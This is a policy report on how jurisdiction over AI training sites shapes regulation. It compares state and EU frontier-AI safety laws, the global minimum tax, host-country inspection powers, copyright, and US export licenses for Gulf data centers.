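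In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose one of these companies earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The company's home government can collect the missing €10 million, and if it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low rate then no longer attracts the company and only loses the country revenue, so the country has a reason to charge 15% itself. Ireland, whose standard rate is 12.5%, has charged large groups 15% since 2024.

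The exemptions matter for data centers because a company can exclude from the minimum tax profits equal to 5% of its payroll and 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment in a country, with higher percentages until 2033. At the 5% rate, the buildings and equipment alone at a site that cost $32 billion, like Abilene, would exclude about $1.6 billion of profit in the first year. A foreign host with no corporate tax could save the developer up to $240 million that year without triggering the minimum tax. The saving shrinks as the chips lose value, unless the owner replaces them.

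In January 2026, the countries in the agreement exempted groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other governments collect on profits earned outside their own territory. The United States applies its own minimum taxes to these groups instead, and host countries can still charge the 15% minimum tax on profits earned in their territory. The same package gave countries more room for tax incentives tied to real investment or production, so some of the competition is likely to move from tax rates to incentives. The agreement doesn't limit competition between Ohio and Indiana to exempt servers, because it never covered sales taxes and it calculates a company's tax rate for each country as a whole.

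### Where training sites fit

The cases differ in how easily a company can leave, who suffers if the host is lenient, and whether another government can step in:

| Case | Sunk cost of the site | Harm outside the host | Control at the point of sale | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | High in steel and paper, lower in many other industries | Varies, though wind can carry pollution hundreds of miles | Weak, since goods don't show how much pollution making them caused | About 3,000 US counties, plus other countries |
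| Ships | Almost none, because the owner only changes the registration | Most of it | Strong, in ports | At least 69 flags |
| Data protection | Moderate, mainly offices and staff | About 99% of EU users | Strong in principle, but the GDPR gives the host the lead | 27 EU countries |
| Corporate tax | Low for profits on paper, high for factories | Mostly other countries' lost revenue | Limited, so the home government collects instead | More than 100 countries |
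| Training sites | Low before construction, very high afterward | Nearly all harm from the model | Partial, because it misses security during training and models used internally | Many US states, fewer foreign countries |

As with ships, the harm from a training site can fall outside the country that regulates it, but the site is hard to move once built, like a factory. Because training sites need so much power, capital and so many chips, there are far fewer possible hosts than ship registries, which makes an agreement among hosts more realistic than one among registries.

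The pollution record favors a national minimum standard in the United States, because a developer could not avoid it by moving to another state. The EPA's experience suggests that setting the standard isn't enough. The EPA approves state programs and can penalize factories, as well as states that fail to enforce their programs, yet Konisky and Woods still found states competing through enforcement. A national AI standard would need federal inspectors, or at least public records of what state inspectors do.

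The minimum tax is a better model for sites abroad. A home government could require its developers to meet a safety standard wherever they train, and accept the host country's audit if it was equally strict. The host would then gain nothing by dropping its audit, just as a low-tax country gains nothing from a rate below 15%. Most frontier developers are American, so this would depend largely on the US government, which negotiated an exemption from the minimum tax for US companies.

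Ireland's record supports giving other governments a say when one host supervises companies on behalf of everyone. The European Data Protection Board could overrule Ireland because EU law binds all the members, but no comparable body exists for American states or for the countries now bidding for training sites. Checks like those that ports make on visiting ships require much less cooperation, because a large market can impose them alone and the developer has to comply or give up its customers there.

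## Legal analysis: which safety rules depend on where training takes place

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, and a developer cannot avoid any of them just by training somewhere else. The four largest training sites are in Indiana, Tennessee, Texas and Georgia, outside all of these jurisdictions, but the laws can still cover the companies that train there. Host governments have some powers that other governments lack, such as the power to enter the building, but today's safety laws make little use of them.

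### What brings a developer under each law

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to large developers, whose combined revenue with affiliated companies exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Law | What triggers it | Computing threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Start date |
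|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Having trained a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Having trained a frontier model, with a separate filing duty for activity in Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
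| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

A site the size of Colossus 2, running at 40% of its peak speed, would pass the state threshold in less than three days. Spreading a training run across several states wouldn't keep a developer below it, because the laws count all the computing that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning.

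SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover testing for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased model weights. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and, usually every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the company trains its models, has its headquarters or finds its customers.

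That breadth could be challenged in court. California courts generally presume that a state law doesn't cover conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, so a developer training in Texas could argue that SB 53 doesn't apply to it. The argument looks weak for a company based in San Francisco, which would write its framework and file its reports there, but it would be stronger for a company with no staff in California. The US Supreme Court has allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, 2023). However, that law applied only to sales within California, and SB 53 has no such limit.

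Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A model trained in Texas meets that condition once the developer offers it to customers in New York. The act doesn't define "developed", so it might also cover a model trained on chips in Texas by engineers in Manhattan. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of the office that supervises them. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

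In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three laws, notes that Illinois, like California, sets no minimum level of in-state activity for most duties. However, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois.

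The auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the law's section on risk frameworks. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and lets the auditor see unredacted documents. However, DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state agency to see an unredacted audit report. The audit examines the developer's procedures and controls but does not fully test the model.

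Even so, it addresses the problem in the earlier two-state example, where a developer avoided an audit by building in state B. The Illinois audit requirement applies to the company, so building in Indiana instead wouldn't remove it.

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever they are trained. Companies must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that offers such a model in the EU must therefore meet the act's security requirements even if its data center is in Texas.

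A developer that trained a model in Sweden and released it only in the United States would not owe these duties. Hosting a training site gives an EU country no extra authority under this part of the act.

The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in all three states. In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW site earns that much in less than four hours. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in revenue €600 million. The American laws probably depend more on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with regulators than on the fines.

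None of the four largest sites is in a state with a frontier safety law. States may be avoiding such laws to attract investment, but electricity prices and politics could also explain the pattern. Illinois is evidence against the simplest version of the investment explanation, because it had granted tax exemptions to 27 data center projects by 2024 and then passed the strictest of the three laws. Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the country, has ordered a study of independent verification for AI models, according to DLA Piper. A study places no burden on developers, so it is weak evidence of what Virginia would be willing to require.

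Local governments have less freedom. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since January 1, 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois bill reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A county in either state can bargain over water and noise, but it can't pass its own ordinance on testing models, even if it will host the country's largest training site.

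### How federal law could override the states

A federal law can preempt state laws, meaning it replaces them or prevents states from enforcing them. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

The federal government has pressured states in other ways. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state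 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Such pressure may work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI. The center says the new version removes important testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, but the change did not require any developer to threaten to build elsewhere.

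The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require developers training models above 10²⁶ operations to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

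On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set a minimum instead. It would override state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does and leave stronger ones in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of November. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the bill may change again.

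Either version would give developers the same federal duties in Texas as in California, so they could not reduce those duties by moving between states. The version introduced in July would bar states from requiring stricter audits, however strong their position as hosts. A federal minimum would allow states to require them, but a stricter rule tied to a site could still drive away investment.

### Moving one training run twice

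Suppose a developer based in San Francisco with $10 billion in revenue sells its models throughout the United States and the EU. It plans to train its next model in California, then chooses Texas, and finally moves the run to Johor, Malaysia. The table assumes that all four safety laws are in effect.

| Rule | Training in California | Training in Texas | Training in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
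| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| EU AI Act | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Building and environmental permits | California, federal and local rules | Texas, federal and local rules | Malaysian rules |
| Search and seizure at the site | California or federal authorities | Texas or federal authorities | Malaysian authorities |
| American warrant for the company's data | Applies | Applies | Applies, but may conflict with Malaysian law |
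| American export rules for chips | Don't apply | Don't apply | Apply, and may require a license |
| Copyright law on copies made during training | American | American | Mainly Malaysian |

After the move to Texas, the developer keeps every safety duty it had before, but Texas's permits and police powers replace the previous state's. Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that bans certain harmful uses but has no equivalent of SB 53's framework. The move to Malaysia changes more, but the four safety laws still apply.

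These results assume that the developer keeps its customers. If it stopped offering its models in the EU, it would no longer owe most AI Act duties for new models. It could also avoid the RAISE Act by not developing, deploying or operating its models in New York. But giving up its customers in California would not remove its duties under SB 53, at least according to the text, because those duties apply to a developer that has trained the model.

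A developer might use a model inside the company to write code or do research for months before any release, and some of the most serious risks could arise then. The EU's duties generally begin when the model reaches the market, and New York's apply only if the developer trains, builds or runs it partly in the state. SB 53 and the Illinois law would still require the developer to manage the risks of internal use and report its assessments to the state. If courts limited those two laws to conduct within their own states, a developer that kept its offices and computing out of California, Illinois and New York could use a powerful model internally with few or no duties under the four laws.

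### What only the host can do

International law recognizes several grounds on which a government can claim authority over a data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two that matter most here. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct on its territory, as well as conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Malaysia and the United States can therefore both claim authority over an American company's training run in Johor.

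A government can make rules for its companies' conduct abroad, but it has less power to enforce them there because its police cannot enter a foreign data center without the host country's consent. This limits what the government can do in four situations.

Before construction, the host government can refuse a permit or, if its law allows, attach conditions to it. California can't deny a building permit for a data center in Texas, even if the developer's headquarters is in San Francisco.

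Once the site is running, the host can send inspectors to count the chips, check that guards and locks work, and compare the equipment with the operator's records. None of the three state laws provides for data center inspections. Their framework and reporting requirements rely on the developer's own account of what it does, and the Illinois auditor works mainly from documents and interviews with staff. A false report about security at a distant site could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

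If officials need to seize servers as evidence or cut off the power, they have to act through the host country. A contract between a developer and a foreign operator may let the developer shut down its own work remotely, but it can't stop someone else who has physical control of the machines.

Court orders depend less on location. A judge in California can order a company based there to stop a training run in Malaysia and fine it if it refuses. A company whose executives and bank accounts are in the United States would probably obey. But if the judge needed the run to stop within hours, or if thieves had taken over the machines, an order to the company might not be enough. Malaysian authorities could disconnect the site, but an American court would have to ask for their help.

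The host's most distinctive powers are therefore to verify what happens at a site and to stop it. The current state safety laws contain no inspection duties, so competition for sites can't weaken any, but it could discourage a host from creating them.

### Copyright and the place of copying

Copyright is the clearest case in which the place of training has decided a legal claim. Developers usually copy books, pictures and other works to train a model, and each country's copyright law applies mainly to copying within its territory.

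Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for using its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It still claimed that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy by making the model available there. In November 2025 the High Court rejected that claim, finding that the model's weights did not contain copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about some of the generated pictures, and received permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

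Under the High Court's ruling, a developer can avoid British copyright claims over training by training abroad, even if it then releases the finished model in Britain. A British minister who wanted developers to train in the country would therefore be under pressure to relax copyright law. A developer that trains abroad still has to obey the copyright law of the place where it makes the copies.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Recital 106, part of the act's explanatory introduction, applies this requirement to every developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. The stated aim is to prevent developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by using lower copyright standards elsewhere.

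A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. The act requires developers to have a copyright policy, but it does not treat copying in Texas as copying in Germany. The European Commission could fine a developer for an inadequate policy, while a German photographer might still be unable to sue at home over copies made in Texas. How far the duty extends to training abroad is open to dispute.

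The approach could still work for safety. For example, a government could make secure handling of model weights a condition of sale. Compliance would be harder to check than with copyright, where outsiders can at least compare the public summary of training data with their own works.

### American operators in other countries

A host's control also depends on who runs the data center. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States. The projects include existing and planned data centers, supercomputers and cloud services in 123 countries, with about $360 billion in investment. In 2024, they searched for projects in 193 countries with the AI search tool Perplexity, then used ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. Researchers reviewed the information by hand before adding it.

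They used the nationality of each operator to estimate which governments could claim authority over the projects, and used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in projects reported as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside the two groups above | 10% | 11% | 19% |
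| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies are known to operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the investment, so they tend to be large. Among projects whose operator is known, the American share of investment is about 75%. If all the unidentified operators were American, the overall share would be 84%.

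Richardson and colleagues then combined their figures with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46%, they calculated that the American government could have a legal claim over 76% of the total. They call this a rough initial estimate. It mixes existing capacity with planned projects, and the same spending on land or buildings may not buy the same amount of computing in every country. Public information about Chinese data centers is also scarce, so the estimated American share abroad may be too high.

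Epoch AI's figures, which place 72% of AI computing power in the United States and about 10% in China, give a similar result. If American companies operate none of the capacity in China and 56% of the capacity outside both countries, the American government has a possible claim over about 82% of the total. This estimate also relies on the 2024 list, which may not represent the newest training sites.

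A host country that waives its own safety rules to attract an American operator can't waive American ones, so it has less to gain by offering lighter oversight. It also can't promise its own citizens as much control, because the two governments might give the operator conflicting orders. In practice, the outcome of such a conflict would depend on diplomacy and on where the operator had more to lose.

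A host could insist on a domestic operator, but this would have drawbacks and still leave the host subject to American export rules. American companies had some role, including as hardware suppliers, in projects representing 93% of the AI investment in the data, and every AI project whose processors were known used American-designed ones. Richardson and colleagues suggest that countries weigh this loss of control against their need for a large, working data center. About 12% of all the projects had suffered serious setbacks, often because of political or regulatory problems in the host country or shortages of money, energy or chips.

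### Making operators check their customers

Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that operators act as intermediary regulators and check their customers much as banks do. This would make use of the American presence abroad, and it is useful to a government that has authority over the operator but not over the developer.

Heim and colleagues worry that developers would move to operators in countries without such rules. The risk depends on which operators a law covers. A developer could avoid customer checks required only at sites in Ohio by using the same company's site in Indiana. If the federal government required the checks from every American operator, the developer would need a foreign operator with enough power and advanced chips. On the figures above, that would rule out at least 48% of the investment outside the United States. Domestic companies in India, South Korea and elsewhere could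 still offer an alternative, especially as they grow.

A rule for sites on American soil would cover a foreign company renting computing at one of them, but a rule that applied only to American operators might not. To cover both cases, a government would have to write the rule for operators on its territory and for its own companies abroad.

Customer checks add little when the developer and operator are the same company. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and trains models there, so it would be checking its own training. At Abilene, Oracle could report on OpenAI's use of the chips, although it also depends on OpenAI's business. A reporting law would need penalties large enough to outweigh the operator's interest in keeping such a customer, and it would need independent checks for companies that train at their own sites.

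### Whether an American developer could leave the country

Rules that apply to a developer wherever it trains are useful only if the developer can't easily leave the government's jurisdiction. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could block a company from moving abroad.

To become independent of the American government, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and technology. Taking advanced chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them, so the president could stop it under export control rules. After declaring an emergency, the president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign interests. The president could do either without a new vote in Congress, and people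 who break the rules can be sent to prison.

Leaving in secret would be almost impossible, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer might need millions. The company could abandon its American chips and buy new hardware, but it would still depend on manufacturers that rely on American technology and on banks that want to do business in the United States. Redwood Research concludes that a company that left without permission would probably fall behind its rivals.

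The argument about chips is strong because most frontier computing is in the United States and the export rules already cover the hardware. The argument about emergency powers is less certain. The act exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights qualify, though the government might avoid the question by using export controls on the weights. A court also ruled against President Trump's tariffs, which relied on emergency powers too, but Redwood Research responds that those were taxes, while a ban on moving assets is a restriction. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how a court would treat an American company's departure.

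The forecast also depends on who is president. An administration that disliked the company might let it leave, or prefer a deal to a long dispute with an allied country. Redwood Research expects public alarm to make this unlikely, and points to support in both parties for keeping advanced AI in the United States. Lau and colleagues report a bipartisan push in November 2026 for stricter chip export controls, but it concerned sales to China, so it doesn't show how Congress would react to an American developer moving to Canada.

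If Redwood Research is right, federal legislators don't need to fear that a strict safety law would drive existing developers out of the country, though it could still slow those companies or encourage new ones to start abroad. States have no comparable protection, because a developer can move its headquarters from California to Texas without an export license. SB 53 doesn't depend on where a developer has its headquarters, but leaving California would strengthen a developer's legal challenge to it.

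Placing the next site abroad is also much easier than moving the company. A developer can rent a data center in Malaysia while its executives, most of its staff and its bank accounts stay in the United States. It needs export approval for the chips at some sites, including several planned in the Gulf, but it doesn't have to break with the American government. Redwood Research expects even a gradual move of staff and data centers to meet resistance, and cites a Biden administration rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing in the United States. The government has since withdrawn that rule, so it is weaker evidence of how the government would act now.

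Developers have sometimes threatened to leave a jurisdiction while its legislators were debating a bill. An American company would find it hard to leave the United States altogether, so the federal government can largely discount that threat. A threat to build the next site in another state or country is much more credible, and a host government has to take it seriously if its rules apply only on its own territory.

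## Case report: data centers in the Gulf and American export licenses

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and empty land for training sites, but they need advanced chips, and the US government decides who can buy them. It can therefore attach conditions to a data center in Abu Dhabi before the site opens. The conditions it has requested so far show how a home government uses its leverage over a site abroad.

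### What the Gulf offered

American technology companies were already pursuing deals in the Gulf before President Trump's second term. Microsoft had a $1.5 billion investment deal with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that was building data centers. Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to at least three data centers in Saudi Arabia, and Google had announced a partnership with the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, linked the companies' interest in the Gulf to a shortage of power in the United States. It cited a forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 GW by 2030, while American power generation would grow by only about 30 GW.

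Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast, expected the Gulf states to add power faster because they had experience building power plants quickly, plenty of natural resources and lighter permitting. Their governments also wanted to put oil money into new industries. American regulators had just blocked an Amazon plan to expand a data center with power from a nearby nuclear plant.

Most of these deals were for general cloud computing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed building data centers with the UAE but turned to American sites after officials in Washington objected. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told Transformer that the more computing power was abroad, the less influence the United States would have over whether people used it responsibly. The host would gain influence over safety regulation, copyright and access to the chips.

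### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration responded by limiting the number of chips that could go abroad. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It divided countries into three groups, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran could not buy advanced chips. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the limits. About 120 other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced caps.

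An operator that wanted to build a large data center in a capped country could apply for special approval. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) describes a "universal" status, a single authorization to build around the world, which companies from the United States and its close allies could seek. A separate "national" status covered data centers in one country. The main limit on universal operators was that they could place no more than 7% of their global AI computing power in any one capped country, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). At that rate, an operator would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide before it could put 1 GW in the UAE. American operators with universal status also had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

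The rule also placed new controls on exporting model weights and set security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. These measures aimed to keep chips and models away from adversaries, but did not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

The Diffusion Rule's limits never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given companies 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration promised a replacement, but in July 2026 BIS was still relying on a narrower set of older license requirements. These applied to exports to certain groups of countries, and to companies based in Macau or in countries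 under an American arms embargo, such as China. Many countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped could therefore buy chips without a license, but exports to the UAE still needed one.

### What is planned and what is running

Two days after the announcement, Trump attended the unveiling of a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would lead the project with American partners and start with a 1 GW data center, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). This first data center, Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. On the same trip, Trump announced plans for AI data centers in Saudi Arabia. A broader Saudi agreement on AI followed six months later. Humain, a company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, runs most of the kingdom's AI program.

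The announced capacity is far larger than what has been built:

| Project | Capacity | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, full plan | 5 GW | Mostly planned, with the design under revision |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Under construction since 2025 |
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Nearly finished |
| All data centers in the Middle East | About 1 GW | Operating |
| All data centers in the Middle East | 2.2 GW | Under construction |
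| All data centers in the Middle East | 12 GW | Planned |

The regional totals include ordinary data centers and come from JLL, as reported by the Middle Eastern business news service EnterpriseAM in *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 MW as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state AI company as saying work had "never stopped." When it opens, that first part will have about a fifth of the power of New Carlisle, the largest site in the United States.

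The full campus would also put a heavy load on the local grid. At 5 GW, it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Spare energy is one of the country's main attractions, but the UAE would have to build much more generating capacity to keep offering it.

It is also unclear how much frontier training the campus will do. Larry Ellison, the chairman of project partner Oracle, said Stargate UAE would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. He was describing inference, and neither his statement nor the official announcement commits a developer to training a model there.

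### From licenses to open access

In 2025, the United States approved G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The Commerce Department said both companies must meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the details. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Abilene site was running about 100,000 of the slightly older GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW at the end of that year. At that ratio, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 MW, so G42's approval allowed enough chips for only about a third of the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE.

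A new rule on July 10, 2026, went much further. The text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moves the UAE into a group of close export control partners. Most Emirati companies still need a license for advanced chips, but these buyers do not:

- agencies of the UAE government, not including state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027
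- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption is valuable because licenses are slow. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that they can take months and often run late. In the Carnegie model, a six-month wait would erase the UAE's entire lead over the United States. Control over licenses therefore gave Washington substantial leverage over the site, even though it could not regulate the building.

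Saudi Arabia has no comparable exemption. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi license "may be ephemeral," since the United States can revoke it for a particular product or user. She thinks the UAE's closer defense ties and more familiar export controls help explain the difference. Both countries have links to China, so those links do not clearly explain it. G42 divested from Huawei, but some Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

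### What Washington asked for

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for chips and other technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. It also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. The July rule refers to the UAE's help in the war against Iran, and the Wall Street Journal describes the wider access as a reward to the UAE for carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting missiles.

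The other published terms concern diversion, meaning that someone passes the chips on to a buyer the United States has barred. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smuggling. A company must apply to join the approved list, and the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. The criteria the rule mentions are American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance with export controls.

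None of the published terms requires model testing, reports on large training runs or disclosure of safety incidents. The July rule also sets no standard for protecting model weights. It lets the approved American companies import security equipment such as thermal cameras without a license, but does not require them to install any. The unpublished agreements could contain further requirements. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export controls lawyer, says in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that outsiders do not know all the considerations or how the various deals fit together.

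The United States therefore had the leverage to ask for safety commitments but, as far as the public record shows, used it for investment, defense and keeping chips from China. The US government had not made safety commitments a condition even in the Diffusion Rule, which was much stricter about who could have the chips, so a host competing for data centers did not bargain them away.

For now, developers make most decisions about testing and release. OpenAI would still have duties under laws such as California's SB 53 if it trained a model in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati company could use the same kind of chips to train its own model, and such laws would be harder to enforce against it.

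Under the rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their access if they do not "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The rule does not define that phrase, which could mean incorporating in an American state, moving the headquarters or selling a majority stake. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors will own most of G42, according to the Wall Street Journal. Park expects the company to try to keep its status without restructuring.

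If G42 became an American company, American regulators could reach it more easily, and American warrants would cover its data abroad. That would conflict with its business of selling "sovereign AI" to governments and industries that want control over their own computing. Andrew Leber, a political scientist quoted by EnterpriseAM, thinks becoming American would "fatally compromise" that offer. The clause might do more to extend safety law to the Gulf than any other term in the rule, although it does not concern safety.

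The exemption may not last in its present form. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if their party won Congress, and it won in November.

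### What the host controls

The UAE's public demands are about security. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, said in November that operators must secure data centers "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing." In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), he extends this requirement to substations, cables and every vendor with remote access. A developer that managed its training runs from California could presumably count as such a vendor, so a host's security rules could affect how the developer accesses its own models.

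A host country can also give up some of its authority to attract foreign data. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. Under the draft, a foreign government could operate a data center in the kingdom under its own law, by agreement with the Saudi government. The draft would also let a company run one under the law of the country it served. Saudi Arabia would supply the land and power but have much less authority over what happened inside.

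Estonia has had a site of this kind since 2019. It keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center that local officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that it was "a big ask" for a host to accept sensitive work it could not see.

The Estonian site holds backups. Applying the same idea to frontier training would have a more serious drawback, because inspectors from the host country could lose the right to count chips or check security. An agreement could give that right to the guest government instead. If it removed the right altogether, there might be nobody outside the company who could verify what happened at the site.

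### The strikes and the cost of war

The war with Iran began in February 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, damaging buildings and cutting off power. Brookings reports that fire suppression systems then caused water damage. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones.

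Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map showing it near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Cloud customers had lost data because of a war they may have had no part in, and a developer in Abu Dhabi would risk losing its chips and weights in the same way.

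Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what the war could do to the value of a 100 MW site in the UAE. Without it, the site would be worth 3.5% more than an American one. They considered two scenarios:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
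| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

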